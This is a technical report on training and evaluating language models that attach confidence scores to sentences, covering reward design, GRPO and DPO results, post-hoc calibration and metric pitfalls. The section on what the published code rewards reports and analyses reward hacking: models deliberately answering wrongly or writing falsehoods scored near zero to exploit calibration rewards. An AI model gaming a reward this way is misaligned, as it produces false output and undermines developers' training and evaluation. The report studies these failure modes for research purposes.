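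A linear reward, $-|c-y|$, has expected value $-p+(2p-1)c$. This is linear in $c$, so the best score is 1 when $p$ is above 0.5 and 0 when it is below, rather than $p$ itself. The table gives the expected rewards for a sentence with a 70% chance of being true.

| Score | Log | Squared error | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.61 | −0.21 | −0.42 |
| 0.9 | −0.76 | −0.25 | −0.34 |
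| 1.0 | −∞ | −0.30 | −0.30 |

The choice between the log and squared-error rules depends on how people will use the scores. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a user who accepts an answer only if its score reaches a threshold $t$. A correct accepted answer earns 1, an incorrect one earns −1 and a rejected one earns $2t-1$. If every threshold is equally likely, the average reward is

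$$2cy-c^2=y-(c-y)^2,$$

which is the squared-error rule plus a point for being correct. Giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 leads to a log-type reward instead. The log rule therefore suits a publisher who cares about the difference between 95% and 99%.

### How LoVeC learns its scores

Zhang and colleagues trained LoVeC on 80% of the 7,919 subjects in WildHallu. They first gave the model one pass of supervised training on answers that had GPT-4o's grades in place of confidence scores. They then trained separate versions for another pass with supervised training, GRPO or DPO. Training changed less than 1% of the model's parameters in each version.

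In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes several answers to each question. A frozen copy of the model grades their sentences against retrieved evidence, and each answer of $n$ sentences earns

$$r=\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1+\frac{f_i\log c_i+(1-f_i)\log(1-c_i)}{R_{\max}}\right],$$

where $f_i$ is the grade, $c_i$ is the score, and $\lambda$ and $R_{\max}$ set the scale. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of its group:

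$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{sd}(r)}.$$

If four answers earn 20, 24, 26 and 30, their values of $A$ are −1.39, −0.28, 0.28 and 1.39. Training makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Smaller rewards encourage accurate content and correctly formatted scores.

DPO (direct preference optimization) learns from pairs of answers instead. Zhang and colleagues had the original model write an answer and GPT-4o grade each sentence. The preferred version has those grades as its scores, and the rejected version has the same sentences with random wrong scores. For the Solvik biography, the preferred scores might be 10, 5, 10, 10 and 0, and the rejected ones 3, 8, 7, 1 and 6. The loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ is

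$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability for the answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability before DPO, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred version. Since the sentences are identical, the model can learn only from the scores.

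### What training changed

These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on WildHallu in iterative tagging, where every version scores the same fixed text.

| Version | Brier | ECE-M | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.09 |
| Supervised training only | 0.091 | 0.152 | 0.51 |
| GRPO | 0.057 | 0.025 | 0.57 |
| DPO | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.60 |

Supervised training greatly improved ranking but left the model overconfident. One likely reason is that this training teaches the model how often each grade occurs, whereas the test uses only the model's most probable score. If 60% of sentences of a certain kind get a grade of 10 and the rest get a 2, their average grade is 6.8, but the most probable score is 10.

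Supervised training also penalizes 9 and 0 equally when the grade is 10, while the GRPO reward is much higher for 9. Zhang and colleagues examined how likely each version was to give each score after a true sentence about King's College, Cambridge. In the GRPO version, the scores ranked in order from 10, the most likely, down to 0. In the supervised version, 0 was the second most likely score, after 10. A false sentence gave a similar result, but two sentences are too few to establish the pattern.

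DPO's low calibration error is harder to explain. Its rejected scores are random, so its ideal solution also favours the most common grade over the average one, and a rejected 9 counts as much against the model as a rejected 0. DPO should therefore have the same weakness as supervised training, yet its ECE-M was a third of supervised training's.

The choice of reward mattered less than the theory might suggest. GRPO had an ECE-M of 0.025 with the log reward, 0.087 with squared error and 0.108 with the linear reward. Zhang and colleagues credit the log reward's success to its being a proper scoring rule, but squared error is also a proper scoring rule. The log reward's steeper penalty for confident mistakes is a better explanation. The linear reward does less harm with graded labels than with binary ones, because the confidence score that maximizes it is then the median grade, which needn't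 be 0 or 1.

Both versions also did well on biographies and PopQA, two question sets they hadn't trained on. The table shows ECE-M for GRPO, then DPO.

| Model and setting | WildHallu | Biographies | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fixed text | 0.025 / 0.050 | 0.042 / 0.073 | 0.062 / 0.017 |
| Llama, its own text | 0.082 / 0.054 | 0.111 / 0.061 | 0.051 / 0.040 |
| Gemma, fixed text | 0.056 / 0.013 | 0.111 / 0.073 | 0.181 / 0.132 |
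| Gemma, its own text | 0.046 / 0.022 | 0.037 / 0.042 | 0.089 / 0.082 |

The weakest result is Gemma's on fixed PopQA text, where the GRPO version did worse than the sampling method LUQ, which had an ECE-M of 0.151. The GRPO version of Llama was also less well calibrated on its own WildHallu answers than on the fixed ones.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the Llama versions of LoVeC on short-answer questions from TriviaQA. They compared them with the model from *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026), which also learns from a log reward but gives one score per answer. That model had an AUROC of 0.859 and an ECE of 0.022, compared with 0.712 and 0.069 for LoVeC's DPO version. The *Rewarding Doubt* model had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on 174,000 TriviaQA questions, while LoVeC trained on about 5,600 WildHallu examples. Even so, sampling, which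 needs no training, ranked the answers slightly better than LoVeC did, with an AUROC of 0.734.

LoVeC also works without training labels from GPT-4o. When Llama used the retrieved evidence to grade its own answers for DPO, Spearman correlation fell only from 0.60 to 0.58. ECE-M rose from 0.050 to 0.098, slightly above the 0.090 from supervised training on the same grades. With these labels, DPO improved ranking over supervised training but not calibration. GRPO also used a copy of Llama as its grader, yet it had the lowest ECE-M when GPT-4o supplied the test labels.

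### What the published code rewards

The reward code that Zhang and colleagues print differs slightly from the log rule. It replaces a probability of 1 with 0.999999, because otherwise the penalty for a false sentence with a score of 10 would be infinite. It rescales the result to range from −10 for the worst to 10 for a perfect one. It then raises the absolute value of that number to the power 1.5, keeps the original sign, and adds up to 1.5 points for accuracy.

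A model that can write only whole numbers has to decide when to use 10 instead of 9. With true-or-false labels and the same limit on extreme probabilities, the plain log rule favours 10 when

$$p\,\log\frac{0.999999}{0.9}>(1-p)\,\log\frac{0.1}{0.000001}.$$

The logarithms are about 0.105 and 11.5, so the odds of truth must be better than about 109 to 1, which means $p$ must be above 0.991. The printed code gives the following rewards, leaving out the accuracy bonus, which doesn't depend on the score.

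| Score | Sentence is true | Sentence is false |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30.90 | 17.21 |
| 10 | 31.62 | −31.62 |

A score of 10 gains 0.72 points if the sentence is true and loses 48.8 if it is false, so it is worth giving when the odds that the sentence is true are above about 68 to 1, or a probability of 0.985. Similar calculations give the range of probabilities for which 9 is the best score.

| Rule | Lowest probability for a 9 | Lowest probability for a 10 |
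|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.850 | 0.950 |
| Log | 0.855 | 0.991 |
| Printed code | 0.835 | 0.985 |

Even with perfect training, a 9 could mean anything from an 84% to a 98% chance. Someone who wants to publish only sentences with at least a 95% chance of being true couldn't tell which 9s qualify. The cutoff for 10 also depends on the arbitrary number the code uses in place of 1. If that number were 0.999 instead of 0.999999, the plain log rule would favour a 10 for any chance above 97.8%.

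The code raises another problem because LoVeC writes the sentences as well as the scores. A false sentence with a score of 0 earns 31.6 points, while a sentence with a 70% chance of being true and a score of 7 earns 28.6 on average, including the accuracy bonus. By this calculation, the model would earn more by writing an obvious falsehood and scoring it 0 than by writing a sentence with less than about a 95% chance of being true. Zhang and colleagues also mention a reward for informativeness, which isn't in the printed function and might reduce this incentive.

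Models sometimes exploit rewards for calibration. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 3B to answer questions and score its answers. When they rewarded only calibration, with either the log or squared-error rule, accuracy on easy mathematics questions fell to almost zero, compared with 95% when they rewarded only correct answers.

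Adding a point for correctness doesn't always solve the problem. With the log rule plus one point, a model that is right with probability $p$ earns an average of

$$p+p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

If a model gets one point for a correct answer minus a logarithmic penalty for miscalibrated confidence, its average reward is negative until its chance $p$ of being right reaches about 0.65, even when its stated confidence equals $p$. A wrong answer with a confidence near 0 gets a reward close to zero, so on hard questions the model can do better by answering wrongly on purpose. On the hardest questions in one test, accuracy fell from 21% to 2%, and the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With a squared-error penalty instead, the average reward is $p^2$, which always rises with the chance of being right. Accuracy with that reward stayed close to that of a model trained only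 for correctness.

LoVeC shows no sign of having learned to write deliberate falsehoods. The length and average accuracy of the GRPO version's answers barely changed. The variety of its sentences stayed at 0.569 on a scale based on differences in meaning, and its vocabulary was almost as varied as before. The DPO version's sentence variety fell slightly to 0.540, about the same as after supervised training. Zhang and colleagues also read 100 answers from each version and found no repetitive loops or copied prompts. The short training and the penalty for drifting may have kept the model from learning to write falsehoods. But none of these checks measures how specific the sentences are. A model could replace "She was born in 1871" with "She was born in the 19th century" without making its answers shorter or less varied.

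### Truth and calibration in one reward

CURE, which lists claims and their scores before it writes an answer, provides evidence against training for truth and calibration together. Liu and Wang first used supervised examples to teach it the format, with high scores for supported claims, around 0.5 for unclear ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. They then used GRPO to reward relevant claims that a checker could verify and that matched the model's reasoning.

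The next stage used DPO to improve the scores. For each prompt, Liu and Wang sampled four responses and took the one with the worst Brier score. A larger Llama model corrected its scores and its reasoning about confidence but kept the claims the same. The corrected response became the preferred one. In the last stage, GRPO rewarded each response by

$$r=\sum_{k=1}^{N}(z_k-0.6),$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is true and 0 if it is false. A claim therefore raises the expected reward only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. This reward changed only the words of the claims, so that the model wouldn't lose what it had learned about scoring.

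Liu and Wang compared this approach with a single GRPO reward for both goals:

$$r=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[z_k+1-(z_k-p_k)^2-0.6\big].$$

The results are from FactBench, a set of prompts that often lead models to make mistakes.

| Training after the first stage | True claims | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| GRPO for truth and calibration | 83.9% | 0.154 | 0.192 | 0.620 |
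| GRPO for calibration alone | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.197 | 0.602 |
| DPO for calibration | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
| DPO, then GRPO for truth | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |

With the joint reward, about 95% of the scores ended up above 0.9. Liu and Wang give two reasons. High scores were right more often as the share of true claims rose. GRPO also compares whole responses, which differ much more in how many of their claims are true than in how well their scores match whether the claims are true.

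The size of the rewards supports this explanation. Suppose 84% of claims are true and the model can't tell which ones. Under squared error, scoring them all at 0.95 instead of 0.84 lowers the reward by only 0.012 points per claim. Turning one false claim into a true one raises it by 2 points if the claim's score is 1.

LoVeC's reward gives much more weight to calibration than CURE's joint reward does. Under LoVeC's printed code, lowering a false sentence's score from 10 to 3 earns 94% as much as making the sentence true and keeping the 10. Under CURE's reward, lowering a false claim's score from 1 to 0.3 earns 46% as much as making the claim true and keeping the 1. CURE also adds up rewards over claims, and even a false claim with a score of 0 earns 0.4 points, so a response can gain reward by listing more claims. LoVeC instead averages over sentences. These differences could explain why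 GRPO worked for one system and not the other, but nobody has tested them by changing one at a time.

The findings also partly agree. In the FactBench table, DPO improved AUROC but not ECE or the Brier score, and GRPO used for calibration alone had a lower ECE than DPO. In LoVeC's main test, GRPO likewise had the lower calibration error and DPO the better ranking, though this reversed when Llama scored its own WildHallu answers. Liu and Wang prefer DPO because they give more weight to AUROC, arguing that a model can do well on ECE and the Brier score by always predicting the average accuracy.

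If the accuracy and Brier score in the last row of the table cover the same claims, giving every claim a score of 0.844, the accuracy figure, would have produced a Brier score of 0.132, much better than CURE's 0.195. The comparison may be unfair to CURE, because the accuracy figure might include only claims that passed its threshold of 0.8.

DPO's effect also varied between datasets. On biographies, it lowered ECE from 0.438 to 0.195 and raised AUROC from 0.618 to 0.688. But confidence based on the original model's token probabilities was better still, with an ECE of 0.124 and an AUROC of 0.691. On LongFact, DPO raised AUROC from 0.598 to 0.656, which only returned it to its level before the first round of GRPO.

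### Starting scores and finer scales

Reinforcement learning can improve only the scores that a model actually tries. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three recent open models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of writing score $i$, $u_i$ is that score's expected reward and $J$ is the average reward, then training pushes the score up or down in proportion to

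$$\pi_i(u_i-J).$$

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model gives it a score of 0.9 in 98% of attempts and 0.3 in the other 2%. Under squared error, 0.3 earns a higher reward on average, but training pushes the model towards it about 13 times more weakly than if the model wrote each score half the time.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues add a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target score halfway between the share of correct answers and the answer's own label, which is 1 if correct and 0 if incorrect. If 40% of the answers are correct, a correct answer gets 0.7 and an incorrect one gets 0.2. They then select equal numbers of examples for each target score, so that the model is trained on the whole range.

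This stage improved calibration and ranking on average for all five reinforcement-learning methods tested. With the squared-error reward that Wu and colleagues derive, it lowered ECE on general questions from 0.312 to 0.182 and raised AUROC from 0.694 to 0.713. Without reinforcement learning, though, it lowered AUROC on those questions from 0.657 to 0.612. LoVeC and CURE also started with supervised scores that included low values, but neither balanced them in this way. A shortage of low scores could therefore have contributed to CURE's problem, though Liu and Wang didn't test this.

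Another approach avoids written numbers altogether. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, reserve two tokens, H and L, and calculate the score from the model's probabilities for them:

$$c=\frac{\pi(H)}{\pi(H)+\pi(L)}.$$

The score can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly, without the model first having to generate a better number. In mathematics, the new method gave 372 usable thresholds, compared with 15 for a model trained with the squared-error reward to write its confidence. When each model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, accuracy was 98.6% with the new method and 95.2% with written scores.

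Fan and colleagues also tried averaging the numbers the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the one it wrote. This improved ranking without further training, but the scores were less well calibrated than those from their full method. LoVeC could use the same average. If its model gave 10 a probability of 0.6 and 2 a probability of 0.4, the score would be 6.8 instead of 10.

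Zhang and colleagues tried a related approach, adding a regression loss to LoVeC's supervised training, but it raised ECE-M from 0.152 to 0.198. Their version learned from a fixed set of answers, while Fan and colleagues' model learned from answers it generated throughout training. Fan and colleagues suggest extending their method to open-ended tasks with graded labels, which would include scoring sentences.

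Most of this work gives one score to each answer. LoVeC has applied the log reward of Rewarding Doubt to sentences, but Tan et al., Wang et al. and Fan et al. tested their methods only on single answers. Wu et al. came closer to sentence-level scoring by scoring each step of mathematical solutions. They had labels only for the final answers, so they combined the step scores and based the reward on the combined score. Multiplying the scores can hide overconfidence, because ten steps at 0.8 give about 0.11, which looks reasonable for a wrong solution even though every step scored high. Using the lowest score instead encourages the model to give its weakest step a low score.

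On very hard problems, with GPT-5 judging the steps, the lowest-score version had an AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.741 for the multiplication version and 0.617 before training. The lowest-score version's calibration error was still 0.258. The method also requires a final answer that depends on the steps, and a biography has no such answer.

### Correcting scores afterwards

Post-hoc calibration uses labelled examples to fit a mapping from raw scores to how often sentences with those scores were true. For example, a checker might label 100 sentences, 20 at each of five raw scores, and the developer might then fit three common mappings to the results.

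| Raw score | True sentences | Two bins | Logistic | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 of 20 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.375 |
| 0.6 | 7 of 20 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.375 |
| 0.7 | 11 of 20 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 13 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 17 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

Binning groups similar scores and replaces each one with the share of true sentences in its group. Here, 26 of the 60 sentences in the lower bin are true, which gives 0.43, and 30 of the 40 in the upper bin are true, which gives 0.75.

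Logistic fitting, also called Platt scaling, uses a smooth curve,

$$g(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}},$$

and chooses the values of $a$ and $b$ that make the observed labels most likely. For these data they are about 5.242 and −3.396. The curve needs little data because it has only two adjustable numbers, but it fits badly if the real relationship has a different shape.

Isotonic regression can fit any curve in which a higher raw score never gets a lower corrected score. It starts with the observed share of true sentences at each raw score and merges neighbouring shares that are in the wrong order. The shares at 0.5 and 0.6 are 0.40 and 0.35, so the method combines them into 15 true sentences out of 40 and assigns both scores 0.375. The other shares are already in order. Isotonic regression is more flexible than a logistic curve, but it can fit noise in a small sample.

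All three mappings correct the overconfidence in this example, but they affect ranking differently. The logistic curve keeps the raw scores in the same order, so their AUROC stays at 0.69. Grouping the scores into two bins lowers it to 0.65, because a sentence with a raw score of 0.5 ties with one at 0.7. Isotonic regression also creates a tie, but in this sample this raises the AUROC slightly because the merged scores were in the wrong order.

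Amit and colleagues found the same conflict on SALT, where binning lowered ECE but harmed ranking. More bins would preserve more of the order, but each would contain fewer examples. If 90% of the labelled sentences in a bin are true, the standard error of that share is about 0.07 with 20 sentences and 0.03 with 100. LoVeC avoids some of this conflict because it has only 11 possible scores. A developer with enough labels could give each score its own bin without creating new ties, unless two bins had the same share of true sentences.

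On WildHallu, LUQ ranked sentences about as well as the GRPO version of LoVeC, but its ECE-M was much higher, at 0.215 against 0.025. LoVeC had been trained on thousands of graded WildHallu answers, while LUQ's scores had not been corrected. A fairer comparison would first use the same grades to fit a mapping from LUQ's scores to probabilities of truth.

Correcting LUQ's scores afterward would probably leave some of the gap in Brier score between LUQ and the GRPO version. If ECE-M is the usual binned average, an ideal correction would lower LUQ's Brier score by at least $0.215^2$, or 0.046, from 0.145 to 0.099 or less. This calculation doesn't show whether LUQ would reach the GRPO version's 0.057.

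A correction fitted to one kind of question may fail on another. With plain prompting, Llama's calibration error (ECE-M) was 0.060 on WildHallu but 0.241 on biographies. A correction fitted on WildHallu would therefore change the scores little on average and leave most of the error on biographies. The GRPO version, also trained only on WildHallu, had an ECE-M of 0.042 on biographies, so training probably transferred better here than a later correction would have.

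Training and later correction can also be combined. Gemma's GRPO version ranked fixed PopQA sentences fairly well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.64, but had an ECE-M of 0.181. Fitting a logistic curve to a few hundred labelled PopQA sentences might correct most of that error without retraining the model.

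## What present tests can and cannot show about the scores

Zhang and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.025 for the GRPO version of LoVeC on WildHallu. Llama-3-8B wrote several thousand sentences about one collection of topics, and once these were sorted by score, the average score and GPT-4o's average grade differed by 0.025. This does not show that every sentence LoVeC scores at 0.8 has about an 80% chance of being true. How far the result applies to a new sentence depends on the metric, the labels and the topics tested.

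### Calibration without information

A constant score equal to the average accuracy has an ECE of zero, as the example of scoring every Solvik sentence at 0.6 showed. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) describes such a forecast as perfectly calibrated but uninformative. If nearly every sentence is true, a constant score can have a low ECE without matching the average accuracy exactly. When 95% of sentences are true, scoring them all at 1 gives an ECE of only 0.05. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can look deceptively good in this way.

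LoVeC's untrained baseline comes close to this. The table compares it with the sampling method LUQ on all three sets of questions.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | WildHallu | Biographies | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, ECE-M | 0.060 | 0.241 | 0.237 |
| LUQ, ECE-M | 0.215 | 0.295 | 0.232 |
| Untrained model, Spearman | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| LUQ, Spearman | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The untrained model's large calibration advantage on WildHallu nearly disappears on biographies and is gone on PopQA. It probably arose because the model's usual score happened to be close to the average accuracy on WildHallu. The two methods have almost the same ECE-M on PopQA, so a reader who looked only at that row would miss the large difference in ranking.

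*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) notes that ECE is also biased upwards when bins contain few items. If sentences scored at 0.7 are true 70% of the time, a bin of 20 independent sentences will still show an average gap of about 0.08 between the score and the fraction that are true, purely by chance. With 1,000 sentences the gap shrinks to about 0.01. This bias makes an informative score, which spreads sentences over several bins, look worse than a constant score, which puts them all in one large bin.

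### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score can be split into parts that separate calibration from information. Let $p$ be the share of all sentences that are true, and $r(c)$ the share among those with score $c$. Then, for true-or-false labels,

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(c-r(c))^2\big]}_{\text{miscalibration}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(r(c)-p)^2\big]}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

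The Brier score equals miscalibration minus resolution, plus a term that depends only on the test set. Miscalibration measures how far the scores are from the observed frequencies of true sentences. Resolution, also called discrimination, measures how well the scores sort sentences into groups that differ in accuracy. The last term is the Brier score of a constant forecast at $p$, the fraction of test sentences that are true.

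The formula requires an estimate of $r(c)$. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) uses isotonic regression, the method from the previous section that merges neighbouring scores when their labels are in the wrong order. In the Solvik biography, sentence 4 is true with a score of 0.4 and sentence 2 is false with a score of 0.6, so both get an estimate of 0.5. The other three sentences get 0 or 1, according to their labels. Here are the results for the three sets of scores from the start of the report.

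| Scores on sentences 1 to 5 | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.140 | 0.240 | 0.172 |
| 0.6 on every sentence | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 0.99, 0.96, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 | 0.365 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.365 |

Five sentences are too few for a real estimate, but the arithmetic shows why the first set of scores does best. The third set already has the highest possible resolution, and a later correction could remove its miscalibration, but no correction could add resolution to the second set.

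Resin used the decomposition to recheck a 2022 result by Gupta and Ramdas, who found that a form of binning, applied separately to each class of image, gave image classifiers the lowest calibration error. Resin confirmed that the method reduced miscalibration, but on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, it also removed most of the resolution. The average Brier score more than doubled, and the share of images classified correctly fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. Isotonic regression with some smoothing improved calibration without this loss. The loss would probably be smaller for sentence scores, which involve one probability instead of 100, but a study that reported only calibration error would still not show it.

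### The dispute over metrics

Liu and Wang prefer AUROC to ECE and the Brier score because a model that always predicts the average accuracy can do well on the other two. They are right about ECE. Such a model also gets credit for calibration under the Brier score, but a calibrated model whose scores also carry useful information can always do better, as the first row of the table shows. If a constant forecast beats a model on the Brier score, the model's probabilities are worse for someone who uses them without adjusting them.

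Some of CURE's probabilities have worse Brier scores than a constant score of 0.5, which always gives 0.25, whatever share of the claims is true. CURE's final Brier score on biographies was 0.268 with Llama. With Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, it was 0.288 on biographies and 0.267 on LongFact. The AUROCs in these three tests were between 0.62 and 0.68, so the scores did contain information about which claims were true, but they needed correcting before anyone could treat them as probabilities.

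Liu and Wang also use their argument to explain why the original Llama model had better calibration figures than CURE on biographies. They suggest that Llama gave uniformly low scores to mostly inaccurate claims. But Llama's AUROC was also slightly higher, at 0.691 compared with 0.676, which uniform scores couldn't produce.

AUROC has the opposite weakness to ECE because it depends only on the order of the scores. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) make this argument about AI agents that estimate their chance of finishing a task. In their experiments, recalibrating the estimates could greatly change a proper score while barely affecting measures of ranking. They favour proper scoring rules because decisions such as when to hand a task to a person depend on the values of the estimates.

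Zhang and colleagues sensibly ask for good results on Brier score, ECE-M and Spearman correlation together. This standard would be easier to apply if studies also reported the Brier score of a constant forecast equal to the share of sentences that are true. A Brier score of 0.10 is good when half the sentences are true, because the constant forecast would get 0.25, but poor when 95% are true, because the constant forecast would get about 0.05.

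### Fact-checkers that are too strict or too lenient

All of these metrics treat the fact-checker's labels as the truth. The human check of GPT-4o's grades described earlier found a rank correlation of 0.88, but rank correlation compares only the order of the grades, so it can't show whether they are too high or too low overall.

Even a small bias in GPT-4o's grades could matter. LoVeC's reported error of 0.025 is a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale, so a bias of half a point would be twice as large as the error. Zhang and colleagues could check for bias by comparing average human and GPT-4o grades at each level of the scale.

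The effect is easiest to calculate with true-or-false labels. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects a share $f$ of true sentences and wrongly accepts a share $g$ of false ones. If a share $q$ of some group of sentences is really true, the checker will accept

$$a=(1-f)\,q+g\,(1-q).$$

Suppose the checker rejects 10% of true sentences ($f=0.10$) and accepts 5% of false ones ($g=0.05$). If the model's scores are perfectly calibrated, the checker will accept $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.05=81.5\%$ of the sentences scored 0.9. The checker's mistakes make the model look overconfident. The table adds a more lenient checker that rejects the same share of true sentences but accepts half of the false ones.

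| Score, and real share true | Strict checker accepts | Lenient checker accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.135 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.305 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.645 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.815 | 0.86 |

The lenient checker is a realistic case. VeriScore, which supplied the labels for CURE, accepted half of the unsupported claims in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues described earlier. With labels like these, a model that correctly gave doubtful claims low scores would look badly underconfident, and training on the labels would teach it to raise those scores.

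If researchers know both error rates, they can recover the real share by solving for $q$:

$$q=\frac{a-g}{1-f-g}.$$

For the strict checker, the correction recovers the original value, $(0.815-0.05)/0.85 = 0.9$. It assumes that the checker's error rates are the same at every score. But a checker may make more mistakes about obscure people, because it finds less evidence about them, and the model may also be least sure about them. Human annotators would then have to label a sample at each score level instead of one sample overall.

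### Label errors that favour one method

Label errors can also change which method seems best. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) distinguishes errors that are unrelated to a method's scores from errors that are correlated with them. Unrelated errors pull every AUROC towards 0.5 but don't systematically favour any method. When the checker and the scoring method share a bias, the method gets credit for agreeing with the checker's mistakes.

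For example, suppose half the sentences in a test are long and half are short, and half of each group are true. A score that depends only on length, high for short sentences and low for long ones, has an AUROC of 0.5. If the checker marks 40% of the true long sentences as false, the same score appears to have an AUROC of 0.60.

Santilli and colleagues found this pattern in real tests of short question answering. They compared eight scoring methods across four models and four datasets, and marked the answers in seven ways. The ranking of the methods depended on how the answers were marked. Measures of word overlap with a reference answer can penalize long answers, just as multiplying token probabilities does. A score based on answer length alone was competitive with serious methods when marking used word overlap or embedding similarity, but it came last when language models did the marking.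 On 450 answers that people had also marked, the language models agreed with the human marks more closely than the other marking methods did.

Language models are therefore the better judges of answers, but Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model to judge answers and score confidence, because it may make the same mistakes in both roles. They also suggest that judges and written confidence scores could share a bias towards certain vocabulary or styles.

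LoVeC raises a related concern because GPT-4o both supplied the grades used to train the DPO version and graded the test. If GPT-4o grades a certain kind of sentence too highly, the DPO version could have learned to do the same, whereas LUQ did not learn from those grades. The previous section reported that ECE-M nearly doubled when Llama supplied the training grades. That fits this concern, although GPT-4o's grades may also have been more accurate. The GRPO version is only a partial check, since it used Llama as its grader but began with supervised training on GPT-4o's grades. Human labels for a few hundred test answers would help settle whether the DPO version learned GPT-4o's grading errors.

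### Sentences from the same answer

A test of several thousand sentences contains less evidence than its size suggests. If a model confuses Maren Solvik with another botanist, most of the sentences in her biography will be wrong for the same reason. Ordinary formulas for statistical error treat each sentence as separate evidence, so they understate the uncertainty in the test's results.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) corrects for this with clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. If $s_{i,k}$ is the result for sentence $i$ of answer $k$, $\bar s$ is the average and $n$ is the number of sentences, the corrected standard error is

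$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_k\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,k}-\bar s)(s_{j,k}-\bar s)} .$$

The added term is large when sentences in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose there are four answers of five sentences each, and every sentence is true in two answers and false in the other two. Accuracy is 50%, and the ordinary standard error for 20 sentences is 0.11. The corrected standard error is 0.25, the same as for four independent observations.

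The WildHallu test set has roughly 4,800 sentences, from 792 answers of about six sentences each. If results for sentences in the same answer had a correlation of 0.3, which is only a guess, these sentences would be worth about 1,900 independent ones for measuring accuracy. The sentences in the 183 biographies would be worth about 440. On the biographies, the GRPO and DPO versions of LoVeC have Spearman correlations of 0.647 and 0.656, a difference probably too small to show which version is better.

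There is no equally simple formula for ECE or AUROC, but researchers can resample. They draw answers at random, with repeats, until they have as many as in the original test, keeping all the sentences in each answer. They then recalculate the metric and repeat the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval. To compare two methods, they should calculate both results on the same draw each time and look at the difference. The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples this way.

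The size of the correction for clustering varies. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of research ideas written by language models, compared 1,200 pairs of proposals in 200 groups. Resampling the groups instead of the pairs widened the confidence intervals by 11% to 27% but did not change the order of the models. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that standard intervals can be too narrow on small tests even when they allow for clustering, and that a Bayesian model of the clusters did better. This matters for human checks of labels, which tend to be small. For example, the 312 sentences in LoVeC's check came from only 50 answers.

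### Calibration within groups

Larger samples don't help if the average itself is misleading. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.8 to many sentences, and 90% of them are about famous people. If 85% of those sentences are true but only 35% of the ones about obscure people are, the overall share is

$$0.9\times0.85+0.1\times0.35=0.80 .$$

The scores look perfectly calibrated, but a reader who asks about an obscure botanist should expect most of the sentences scored 0.8 to be false. Calibration within groups requires the scores to match frequencies separately for each group. If $G$ is the set of sentences in a group, the condition is

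$$\Pr(y=1\mid c=q,\;G)=q .$$

Multicalibration requires this, to within some tolerance, for many groups that may overlap, such as women, scientists and women scientists.

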